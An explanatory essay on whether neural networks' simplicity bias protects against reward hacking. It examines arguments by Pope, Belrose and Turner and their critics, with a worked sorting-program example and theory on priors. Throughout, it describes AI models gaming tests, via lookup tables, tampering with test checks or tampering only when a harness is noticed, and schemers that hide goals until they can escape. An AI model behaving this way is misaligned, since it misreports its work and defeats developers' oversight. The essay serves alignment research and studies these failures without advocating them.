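# The argument that simplicity bias protects against exploits of training objectives

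## Training objectives, exploits and simplicity

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose a score, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the score is good. Usually a vast number of settings would score equally well, and the ones that training reaches tend to compute fairly simple functions. Machine-learning researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Some of them, notably Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argue optimistically from such tendencies that if a way of scoring well without doing the intended task is convoluted, training is unlikely to find it. How reassuring this is depends on what "simple" means, and on whether the convoluted method scores better than doing the intended task or only equally well.

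### How training changes a model

The *training objective* is the score that training increases, or the measure of error (the *loss*) that it reduces. For a network that labels photographs, the loss might measure how little probability the network gives to the correct label. For a language model that writes code, the score can come from running the code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an objective of this kind, in which a compiler checks the model's answers to programming problems against a fixed set of test cases. The model gets a further reward for using the required answer format.

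Gradient descent improves the objective in small steps. Write $\theta$ for the whole list of weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. The procedure moves every weight a little in the opposite direction,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then it does the same again with fresh data, often many thousands of times. Nothing in the formula refers to what the designers had in mind. Whatever they wanted reaches the weights only so far as $L$ captures it.

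In supervised learning, people supply inputs labelled with the correct answers, and the loss measures how far the model's answers are from those labels. In reinforcement learning, the model isn't given correct answers. It produces an output, some process returns a number (the reward), and training makes outputs with high reward more likely. The model's *policy* is the rule, held in its weights, by which it chooses outputs.

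DeepSeek's procedure shows the mechanics. For each question it drew 16 answers from the current policy, scored them all, and gave answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Gradient steps made answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The objective also contained a *KL penalty*, a term that lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference version of itself. DeepSeek gave this term a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so in effect the penalty limited how fast the policy moved more than how far.

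This kind of training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, so an exploit that is never sampled isn't reinforced, however high its reward would have been. But the reward is a single number, which doesn't show whether an answer was good or what was good about it.

### A sorting program and its tests

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to write a program that sorts any list of numbers in ascending order. They cannot check every list, so they run the model's programs on a small set of tests, each a list paired with its correctly sorted version. They might use the reward scale from *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which gives +1 to a program that passes all its tests, −0.3 to one that fails any of them, −0.6 to one that crashes, and −1 to one that does not compile.

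The model could earn the full +1 by writing a real *sorting rule*, such as one that repeatedly picks the smallest number left. If it can see the tests, or meets them often enough in training to learn the answers, it could also write a *table* that holds the answer to each known test and returns nothing useful for any other list. Or it could use *tampering*, writing a program that sorts nothing and interferes with the checks so that they report success.

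The sorting rule is the *intended solution*, the behaviour that the designers wanted the objective to produce. The table and the tampering are *exploit solutions*, or exploits, which score well on the training objective without doing what the designers wanted. *Reward hacking* means finding or using an exploit, in reinforcement learning or in any scored task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early description of a clever "easy" solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". One of its examples is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess, and closes its eyes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives an example closer to the sorting one, in which passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) is a proxy for working code.

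Gradient descent cannot distinguish a proxy from the goal it stands for. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out, in a discussion of software-engineering tasks, that training reinforces an exploit just as it would reinforce a real solution. Both exploits also appear in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, which lists "visible-test overfitting" and "test-oracle tampering" among the shortcuts an agent may use to satisfy its tests.

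*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts a real precedent for the sorting task. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried out GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by breeding variants of them and favouring those that pass more tests. They gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. The episode shows that an exploit can be simple, since a program that always returns an empty list is about as simple as a program can be. It isn't evidence about the biases of gradient descent, because GenProg's search was evolutionary.

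### Why the data do not settle the matter

The tests fix the program's output only on the tested lists, so each way of filling in the outputs for other lists gives a different function with the same perfect score. The sorting rule is one of these functions. The table can produce many others, since it can return anything for a list it does not contain. Similarly, a finite set of labelled photographs is compatible with endlessly many ways of labelling the next photograph.

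In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, varying only the scale of the initial random weights. With one plain form of gradient descent at a low learning rate, the network labelled more than 99.5% of its training images correctly at every scale, but its average accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training accuracy alone did not reveal this difference. With a well-tuned training recipe, the gap vanished and accuracy on new images was 94.2%, so the gap is not inherent to gradient descent.

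Many functions fit the training data equally well, so something other than the data must determine which one training finds. This is called *inductive bias*, and it comes from the whole training setup, including the architecture, starting weights, optimiser and learning rate. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes inductive biases as the assumptions by which a learning algorithm generalises beyond its training data, and notes that they can be written as a prior, which gives each function a probability before any data come in.

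*Simplicity bias* is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. Teney and colleagues stress that "simplicity bias" and "inductive bias" are not interchangeable. On one set of images, they found networks that had the same measured complexity but differed in accuracy, so some other inductive bias must have affected the results. Simplicity bias is usually defined as a preference between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), for example, defines it as a tendency to favour simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones are "equally compatible with the data". That definition does not cover cases where the complex hypothesis fits better.

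### Four measures of simplicity

"By some stated measure" is doing a lot of work in that definition. Four measures come up repeatedly in discussions of neural networks.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify a function in a given language. In a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that computes a function is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. Description length applies to anything, but *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) observes that it is difficult to quantify for the functions that neural networks compute.

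*Circuit depth* is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between input and output, when operations that don't depend on one another run in parallel. It matters for neural networks because a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence each time it runs.

*Computation time* is the total number of steps needed to get from input to output, counting each step even when several run in parallel.

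*Low frequency* means that outputs change little when inputs change a little. Teney and colleagues call the opposite sensitivity, where small changes in the input go with abrupt changes in the output. For example, a rule that treats Tuesdays very differently from Wednesdays is sensitive.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity* proposes another measure, the degree of a polynomial that approximates the network, and other researchers use the size of the weights. The measures are partly related. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that training which keeps the weights small already favours functions with short programs quite strongly. But Das and colleagues, reviewing the literature, count "several inequivalent notions of simplicity", and the sorting example shows how much they can differ.

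Take the sorting rule against the table. By description length the rule wins as soon as there are more than a few tests, because the rule is a few lines long however many tests there are, while the table grows with each one. Low frequency also favours the rule. Nudge one number in a list and the sorted list changes by no more than that nudge, whereas with the table the nudged list no longer matches any entry, and the output jumps from the right answer to rubbish. Computation time can point the other way. For a long list the sorting rule has to compare numbers over and over, and the table needs only to recognise the list and copy out the stored answer. The table can be shallower too, since a circuit can compare the input with every stored list at once, while a rule that keeps picking out the smallest number left has to finish each pick before it starts the next. (Cleverer sorting rules narrow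 that gap.)

Description length and frequency agree here as measures of simplicity, but they disagree in other cases. For example, the rule "answer yes if the number of ones in this string is odd" takes one line to state, but it is high-frequency because changing any one digit flips the answer.

Tampering's place in these rankings depends almost entirely on how the developers built the checks. Tampering might take one line of code or long, delicate work.

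Gradient descent shapes the model that writes the sorting program, not the program itself, and even a short program can take a lot of training for the model to learn to write. A language model already trained on thousands of sorting programs may need little further training to write another. The same applies to exploits described in its training data.

### Equal scores and higher scores

Suppose first that the model can already write a correct sorting rule. The rule and the lookup table both pass every test and earn +1. In this *equal-score case*, the exploit and the intended solution score the same in training, so only inductive bias separates them. Under DeepSeek's formula, if all 16 programs in a group pass, some by sorting and some by looking up answers, every reward equals the average and no program has an advantage over any other. If some programs fail, the sorters and the tables have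 the same advantage over the failures.

A simplicity bias can then be the deciding factor, but it favours whichever behaviour is simpler by the relevant measure. It protects the designers if that behaviour is the sorting rule, but works against them if it is something like GenProg's empty list.

Now suppose that the tests include some very long lists with a time limit, and that the best sorting program the model can write runs out of time on one of them. That program scores −0.3, while the table scores +1. In this *higher-score case*, the exploit scores better in training than the best version of the intended solution that the model can reach. A faster sorting program may well exist that would pass every test and restore the tie, but if the policy never produces it, training has nothing to reinforce except the table. A faulty test that rejects correct answers would have a similar effect,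 and even a perfect sorting program would then score lower than the table.

For a group of 15 slow sorting programs and one table, DeepSeek's formula turns those rewards into an advantage of just under 4 for the table and roughly −0.25 for each sorting program. The size of the gap in reward makes no difference, because the formula divides by the spread of the group's rewards. A table that beat the sorting programs by a hundredth of a point would get the same advantage. Not all reinforcement-learning methods rescale rewards in this way, but in all of them training pushes towards higher reward.

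A preference among equals is therefore a weaker protection than resistance to a better score. The first has only to break a tie. The second has to hold out against the objective itself, and the objective keeps pushing for as long as training lasts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to make the contrast exact for learning on labelled examples. They model an idealised learner that picks the function $p$ with the smallest total

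$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is now the description length of the function in bits, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the function's imperfect predictions cost. If an exploit $E$ and an intended solution $I$ fit equally well, $D$ is the same for both and the shorter description wins at any $N$. If the exploit is longer but fits better, it wins as soon as

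$$N > \frac{L(E) - L(I)}{D(I) - D(E)}.$$

A simplicity bias penalizes a more complex exploit by a fixed amount, but the benefit of fitting the data better grows with every example. With made-up numbers, an exploit that takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the intended behavior but saves a tenth of a bit per example would be favored after 10,000 examples.

Real networks are not ideal compressors, and in reinforcement learning the model generates its own data, so the value of $N$ in a training run does not reliably predict when the crossover will occur. But the contrast still matters for interpreting experiments. If a network learns the simpler of two rules that both fit perfectly, that is evidence of how it chooses between rules that score equally well, but it does not show what the network would do if the more complicated rule scored slightly better.

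## The argument as its proponents state it

The optimistic case comes mainly from texts that Pope, Belrose and a third researcher, Alex Turner, wrote in 2023 and 2024. They discuss inductive bias mostly in connection with *scheming*, in which a model behaves well in training as a means to goals that it hides from its developers. Reward hacking is different because a model that passes its tests with a lookup table need not be hiding any goal, and it is rewarded immediately, whereas a schemer expects to benefit later. The claim that simplicity bias also protects against exploits is therefore a reconstruction from arguments about scheming, some of which apply to exploits better than others.

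### Pope on short circuits

In a 2023 essay, Pope argues that AIs will be much easier to control than people, and that this will concentrate power in the hands of large, well-funded organisations. He discusses simplicity bias to answer an objection from Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* The objection, as Pope summarises it, is that an enormous number of goals would each give an AI a reason to do well in training, so the simplest solution is a network that holds some arbitrary goal and works out at run time how to score well.

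Hubinger says that when two rules do equally well in training, the one that emerges depends on which is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. Pope does not dispute this, but he disagrees about which kind of simplicity matters, and thinks it is closer to what he calls a "circuit depth prior". A circuit is the part of a network that carries out some computation, and Pope claims that training favours the shortest circuit that solves the problem.

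Pope's reason is that short circuits leave more of the network free and can sit in more positions. In a twelve-layer network, for example, a circuit that needs all twelve layers in sequence has one possible position, one that needs six consecutive layers has seven, and one that needs two has eleven. These are small factors, so if Pope is right, most of the effect must come from the weights in the unused layers, which can take almost any values that do not interfere with the circuit. More settings of the weights then compute the shallow solution than the deep one, so training is more likely to end up at the shallow solution.

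The argument applies fairly clearly to scheming. A network that works out at run time how to score well has to represent its goal, recognise that it is in training, infer what the training rewards and then do it. A network that has simply learned the task skips most of these steps.

The implication for exploits is much less clear. If a network had to sort lists itself instead of writing a program to do it, the lookup table could again be the shallower solution, in which case a preference for short circuits would favour the exploit. Pope is writing about deception and does not claim that exploits in general need deep circuits.

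### Secret plans and simple values

Pope and Belrose also published a joint essay in 2023, "AI is easy to control", in which they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would make it less likely to plan such things in future. The circuitry behind the plot, they write, "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance". This passage drew several replies, including Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

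This argument is more about waste than simplicity. A plot that doesn't improve the score takes up weights that could, and training will tend to repurpose them. The argument works only if the plot doesn't improve the score, and an exploit improves it by definition. In the case where tampering with the tests earns a higher score, the circuitry for tampering directly improves performance, so if gradient descent removes anything, it will be the circuitry for sorting.

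Even for secret plots, critics doubted that the condition holds. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that an agent with an unrelated goal may understand that it needs a high score to reach that goal. Gradient descent would then improve the agent's ability to score well and leave the goal alone, because the goal motivates the scoring. Sam Marks, whose long comment under Byrnes's post is mostly sceptical, nevertheless agreed that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a model to retain thinking that is not directly useful for getting reward. The disagreement is over whether a hidden goal is useful in this way, whereas an exploit is directly useful for getting reward from the start.

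The joint essay comes closest to a simplicity premise in its claims about human values. Pope and Belrose argue that values "cannot be very complex", since almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. They are claiming that the intended solution is simple, but they do not compare it with any exploit. Pope explained what they meant this claim to support in a comment under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He wrote that human values are easy features for a model to learn and "hook up to decision making", so as models grow more capable, they would become aligned before they could destroy civilisation.

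*Some quick thoughts* grants that a description of human values probably takes less than a gigabyte, but denies that this makes them simple enough for anyone to specify as a training target. *Quick takes* objects instead that an AI would of course work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope thinks this misses his point, which is about the features a model comes to base its decisions on.

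Pope's point about order suggests one possible protection against exploits. If a model learns the intended behaviour early and then rarely tries anything else, it may never sample a high-scoring exploit, so training would have no exploit to reinforce. But this protection depends on what the model happens to try, and it would end once the model found the exploit while exploring. The argument that exploits are too complex for training to find does not appear in any of the passages that Byrnes and the other critics quote from "AI is easy to control".

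### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, try to refute one argument for expecting scheming, which they take from a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. The argument is that a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to get high reward during training. In that sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

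Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting, where it gives a false prediction. A network *overfits* when it matches its training data but goes wrong on other inputs. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore vastly more functions that overfit, and by this reasoning training should be expected to produce one of them. Yet neural networks routinely generalise, as Belrose and Pope illustrate with a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their data perfectly and fail on everything else, so networks generalise even though they can represent functions that overfit.

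They blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how the outcomes are divided up. If the outcomes are the six faces of a die, each has a chance of one in six, which is how dice behave because people made them that way. But if the principle is applied to all the orientations in which the die could come to rest, the die should often end up balanced on a corner.

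Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he put more weight on a "hazy" version of his argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless something explains why training avoids them. Belrose and Pope answer that one could say the same of overfitting, and that experience has since shown that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want".

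The parody applies to exploits because the lookup table from the sorting example is an overfitter. Before anyone had trained a neural network, someone could have argued that training must produce lookup tables because there are so many ways to fill in the untested lists. The parody shows that this would have been a bad argument.

But if we can't predict what training will find from the number of solutions of some kind, we can't take reassurance from that number either, and the optimist still needs a positive reason to think that training avoids exploits. Also, every function in the parody fits the training data perfectly, so the parody covers only the equal-score case. And some exploits generalise very well. A model that has learned to tamper with the checks can tamper with checks it has never seen, and by the standard of the training objective, it has learned a general and dependable rule.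 The tendency of networks to learn general rules therefore doesn't count against their learning a rule of this kind.

### Two biases against scheming

Belrose and Pope give their positive reasons later in the same essay, in a passage on what is known about the biases of neural networks. They describe the passage as very brief and promise to return to the subject in a later post.

The first reason they give resembles Pope's earlier one. Modern deep networks, they write, are "ensembles of shallower networks", so that the output combines many short computations more than it follows a single long one. Scheming seems to involve chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to fit into shallow networks. (A language model runs once for every word or piece of a word that it writes, and it can read back what it has written. It can therefore spread a long chain of reasoning over many runs, so the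 depth of the network limits a model that reasons on the page less than one that has to answer at once.)

Their other reason is that networks lean towards low-frequency functions, whereas a schemer must be highly sensitive to its input. It behaves well until a subtle cue indicates that it is no longer being tested and could escape, and then its behaviour changes completely.

This second consideration applies to some exploits but not others. A model might write honest programs for users but tamper whenever it notices a test harness, the code that runs the tests. Its behaviour depends on a cue, perhaps a small one, so a bias towards low frequency would count against it. The bias would not count against a model that tampers every time, because that model needs no cue. GenProg's empty list is the same for every input, and no function has a lower frequency than a constant.

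Belrose and Pope conclude that people should put very low credence on scheming arising spontaneously, "perhaps 0.1% or less". They base that figure mostly on rejecting the arguments for expecting scheming, because they think little reason to expect it remains without indifference reasoning. They give no comparable figure for reward hacking.

Belrose and Pope are also wary of simplicity arguments in general. Some people argue that schemers are likely because a schemer's goal can be very simple. Belrose and Pope reply that "simplicity" is highly ambiguous. If it means a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then "simple" is just another word for "likely" and can't be judged by intuition. They add a second parody, in which overfitting is "simpler" than generalising because an overfitter can output a constant on everything outside the training set. By the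 same standard, anyone building a simplicity argument on their work can't infer that gradient descent won't find an exploit just because the exploit looks convoluted to a human.

### The counting dispute since 2024

A draft of the counting essay prompted Turner, whose doctoral work was on the theory of reinforcement learning, to write a memo. He repeats the overfitting parody and concludes that the prominent counting arguments give roughly zero evidence for scheming, but his diagnosis is slightly different. He thinks the people who make these arguments count functions when they should ask how much of the space of possible weights computes each function, which is much harder to estimate. Hubinger answered that his own counting arguments had always been about settings of the weights or about programs weighted by their length. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of weights well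 enough to make the first sort of argument, and that the second has little to do with neural networks.

Pope's argument for short circuits is itself a counting argument over weights, which are the right things to count by Turner's standard. But Pope does not estimate how much of the weight space each kind of circuit takes up, so the argument also has Turner's difficulty.

Turner's memo supplies less of the optimistic argument than one might expect from the works it is grouped with. He writes that he is not offering a positive case that alignment is easy, and he leaves simplicity arguments aside. His doubts about scheming concern models that developers train on text and then adjust with light reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects which answers people prefer. He excludes training that aims to make an AI autonomous. He also distinguishes two kinds of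 reward hacking. In the first, training directly reinforces the exploit. He gives this explanation for an OpenAI example in which an AI steering a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points. In the second, an AI decides on its own to pursue its reward signal, which would be a failure of generalisation. He warns against treating the boat as evidence for the second kind. If he is right about the boat, its exploit needs no explanation beyond the fact that circling raised the score.

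The dispute continued in May 2026, when a post on counting arguments in AI safety discussed the essays by Belrose, Pope and Turner. Its author starts from Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on it) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random radius and then a random point along it and draw the chord there at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made. The author thinks the same is true of claims about a "random" goal or a "random" superintelligent AI, and doubts anyone who claims to predict the motives of future AIs with certainty, whether gloomily or cheerfully.

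A critic in the comments argued that under almost any way of sampling, friendly AIs would be a vanishingly small fraction of the capable ones, unless someone built very specific information into the process. The author replied that of all the possible strands of DNA that would yield an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction yield one with legs. This does not make intelligent animals with legs wildly improbable, the author argued, because it is not that hard to create a selection process that reliably produces legs.

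By the end, the author and the critic did not disagree much. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but said it gives less the further the count is from how developers train these systems. The critic said that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the starting odds.

For exploits, the relevant detail of training is the objective. Legs are common among clever animals because selection favoured them. Training likewise favours an exploit if it scores higher than honest work, and the rarity of exploits among possible networks is then little reassurance.

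### From scheming to exploits

With these materials one can set out the argument about exploits as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Training favours simple functions over complex ones.
2. Exploits are more complex than the intended behaviour.
3. The preference for simplicity is strong enough to decide which of the two a model learns.
4. The preference persists in larger models and in reinforcement learning.

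If all four premises hold, training should seldom produce exploits. Pope, Belrose and Turner do not list these premises themselves. The first is in substance Pope's and Belrose's, and possibly Turner's. The others extend what the three wrote about scheming to exploits, which are a different problem.

**Training favours simple functions.** Proponents support this premise with Pope's claim about short circuits and with what Belrose and Pope write about shallow ensembles and low frequency. Hubinger draws the opposite conclusion from a version of the same premise. The premise would be false if networks regularly learned the more complex of two rules that fit their data equally well. Testing this requires fixing the measure of complexity in advance, because otherwise one could call whatever the network learned "simple" after the fact, and no result could count against the premise.

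**Exploits are more complex than the intended behaviour.** Belrose and Pope make a similar claim about schemers, and their claim about human values implies that the intended behaviour is simple. Their closest passage on exploits is a thought experiment in the counting essay, but it suggests the opposite. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for a number of plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier trained to estimate the odds of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest odds. They argue that even with an arbitrarily large number of plans, the system would not choose one that hacks its own server to change the scores, because such a plan does not best express the simple features that separate safe plans from risky ones in the classifier's training data. They expect plans that fool the classifier, for instance by telling staff to keep cleaning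 the operating room and never operate.

They offer this as a reason not to fear elaborate plots, and for that purpose it has some force. But a plan with an excellent score and no surgery is an exploit in the plainest sense, and a simple one. (The example is about a search over plans, with no gradient descent in it, so it illustrates how complex exploits are and says nothing about what training would learn.)

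The premise is false as a general claim if even one exploit is simpler than the intended behaviour by the relevant measure, and GenProg's empty list is such an exploit. Only a narrower claim, about exploits that really are convoluted, could still hold. One commenter on the counting essay thought its core point important and underappreciated, but added that simplicity bias does not solve the alignment problem, because the simplest generalisation need not be the one we want.

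**The preference is strong enough to decide the outcome.** The best textual support for this premise is Belrose and Pope's statement that deep learning is "strongly biased" towards the generalisations people want, and the 0.1% figure shows how strong a claim they were willing to make about scheming. But the evidence behind the statement comes from networks that could have learned any of several functions with the same training score. A network that learned a more complex exploit because the exploit scored slightly better would count against the premise.

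People who accept that the bias exists disagree considerably about its strength. In another online exchange on counting arguments, one participant called the bias towards simple functions real and a cause for "marginal hope and optimism", but thought that a mere "bias toward" was too weak to make the problem go away. A more hopeful commenter estimated the difference between an aligned solution and a deceptive one as 1 to 1,000 bits, and inferred that a little data would be enough to tell them apart. That estimate is a guess. And if a little data can overcome a 1,000-bit advantage for the deceptive solution, a slightly better score can overcome an equal advantage for the honest one, as the compression model of Marty and colleagues implies.

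In a footnote to the counting essay, Belrose and Pope describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the starting policy is the prior and reward is evidence about what to do. This hints at the same difficulty, since enough evidence can overturn a prior. Marks raised the objection directly, writing that good priors will not help if the reward systematically favors the wrong goal.

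**The preference persists in larger models and in reinforcement learning.** Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, provided that developers scale the initial weights and learning rate to suit the width. This evidence again concerns functions that fit the training data, and how they perform on new inputs. The premise would be in doubt if larger models learned complex exploits more often than smaller ones on the same task and with the same scores, or if simplicity stopped predicting what models learn when reinforcement learning replaced labelled data.

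The part about reinforcement learning is where Byrnes and Belrose disagreed. Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, objected that "AI is easy to control" applies only to systems trained much like the language models of the time, which learned to predict human text and then went through RLHF or something similar. Byrnes proposed that its authors should agree in advance to disavow the essay if the most powerful future AI turned out to be trained in a meaningfully different way. (He was careful to add that this would not amount to conceding that such an AI is hard to control, only that the case for it would need a new essay.)

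His main example was an AI built on reinforcement learning that keeps changing its weights while it works on a problem. He argued that if you test such a system and then let it read the morning paper, you no longer have quite the system you tested. He thought the argument about secret plots clearly fails for brains, since a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. His tentative explanation was that brains adjust desires with a cruder learning rule than gradient descent.

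In a comment under Byrnes's post, Belrose, speaking for herself and not for Pope, "flatly" denied that their arguments depended on future AI resembling a language model. She wrote that they hold in a wide range of scenarios, as long as developers use some kind of "white-box optimization", meaning that they update the network's weights directly instead of offering it incentives from outside. She said developers could include continual learning in their experiments and watch what happens. She granted that such learning is less stable, but argued that the instability would hurt a system's capabilities as well as its alignment, so a pessimist would have to show that it hurts alignment more, and in ways that testing would miss. She also asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so.

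Her reply does formally cover reinforcement learning by gradient descent. DeepSeek's training of R1, for example, counts as white-box optimisation by her definition, because it uses the reward to change the model's weights directly. But she concedes a lot about exploits, because white-box optimisation moves the weights precisely in whatever direction improves the objective. If the objective rewards a lookup table more than a sorting program, it will move the weights towards the table just as precisely.

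Byrnes wrote in a later comment under the same post that he feared someone would conclude that language models are low-risk, then make them more powerful by adding open-ended reinforcement learning, and never ask whether the original reasons still apply to the combination.

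## Theory: how strong the bias is and what score can outweigh it

Whether Byrnes's worry about open-ended reinforcement learning applies to simplicity bias depends on how strongly training favours simple functions and how strongly it favours functions that score better. Both can be expressed in bits, so we can calculate when one outweighs the other, at least for idealised learners.

### What networks compute before training

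The most precise statements of the bias concern networks that nobody has trained yet. If you set a network's weights at random, it will compute some function, usually a useless one. Write $P(f)$ for the share of random settings that produce the function $f$. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applied to neural networks a bound from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with description length:

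$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-(aK(f)-b)}.$$

Here $K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity in bits, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on a function's probability, so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. It also does not establish that networks are biased at all. The underlying theory covers simple maps that send many inputs to the same output. If such a map has a strong bias, the theory predicts that the bias is towards simple outputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) both note that the theory does not explain why networks have a strong bias. The evidence that the bias exists has to come from experiments.

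Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured simplicity bias on Boolean functions of seven inputs. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are 128 possible combinations, and a function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers. There are $2^{128}$ such lists, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times for a network of ten layers, each 40 units wide, and recorded the function each draw produced. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so they estimated it with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which works like a file compressor and gives repetitive lists low values. With weights drawn at an ordinary scale, a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

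They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better on the test than guessing. The networks did much better than that when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. At the ordinary scale, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. So if a designer's intended solution is fairly complex, the bias could lead training to a simpler one that fits the training data just as well.

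### Where the bias stops being enough

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in networks that used the tanh function between layers by raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. Large initial weights put such networks in a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow as they pass through the layers. The networks then generalised much worse on simple targets. Larger initial weights had little effect on networks that used ReLU, another common function.

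Even in the chaotic regime, at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, by the researchers' estimate. This bias was too weak to outweigh the much larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ roughly doubles with every extra bit. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function roughly halves with every extra bit, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At 8, the probability of each function falls more slowly than the number of functions grows, so complex functions dominate, and gradient descent could not overcome this.

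This matters for exploits even when the bias is at full strength. Suppose each of a million different functions exploits some flaw in the scoring, and each takes 20 bits more to describe than the intended solution. Any one of them is a million times less probable than the intended solution, but together they are about as probable. The optimistic argument looks strongest when applied to one particular convoluted exploit, while developers have to worry about all of them. (Whether exploits really need those extra bits is a separate question.)

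### What gradient descent adds

Mingard and colleagues use random weights only as a stand-in for training. They rely on earlier findings that gradient descent reaches a given function about as often as random sampling does when only weights that fit the data are kept. They treat this as true to first order and allow that gradient descent may add other useful biases.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that it can add a good deal. They used small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many settings of the weights gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Turner said this sort of quantity was much harder to estimate than a count of functions. Even the smallest network had about 76,000 weights, too many to try every setting, so they used a random walk through the settings. Each visit to a combination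 of accuracies adds to a penalty that makes the walk less likely to enter that combination again. Once the walk spends about equal time on every combination, the size of each combination's penalty shows how common it is. One of these estimates took 645 hours of computation.

With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical setting of the smallest network's weights that fit all 30 classified 28.5% of new images correctly, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Across three architectures and two sets of images, gradient descent's advantage was always smaller at 600 images than at 30, though in a few cases it widened again between 300 and 600.

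The network's structure seems to account for more of the result as data accumulate, but gradient descent has an effect that $P(f)$ leaves out. The bound is a rough guide to which functions training favors. These networks are also tiny, and Pakman and colleagues say they did not aim to model modern large-scale training directly.

### Trading extra bits against a better fit

Suppose, for the sake of calculation, that a learner starts with probabilities proportional to $2^{-K}$ and updates them by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data. Let the exploit $E$ take $\Delta K$ more bits to describe than the intended solution $I$, and let it predict each example better by $\Delta D$ bits on average. After $N$ examples, the odds are about

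$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{data})}{P(I \mid \text{data})} = 2^{-\Delta K} \times 2^{N \Delta D}.$$

The exploit is ahead once $N \Delta D > \Delta K$, the same crossover as in the compression model of Marty and colleagues.

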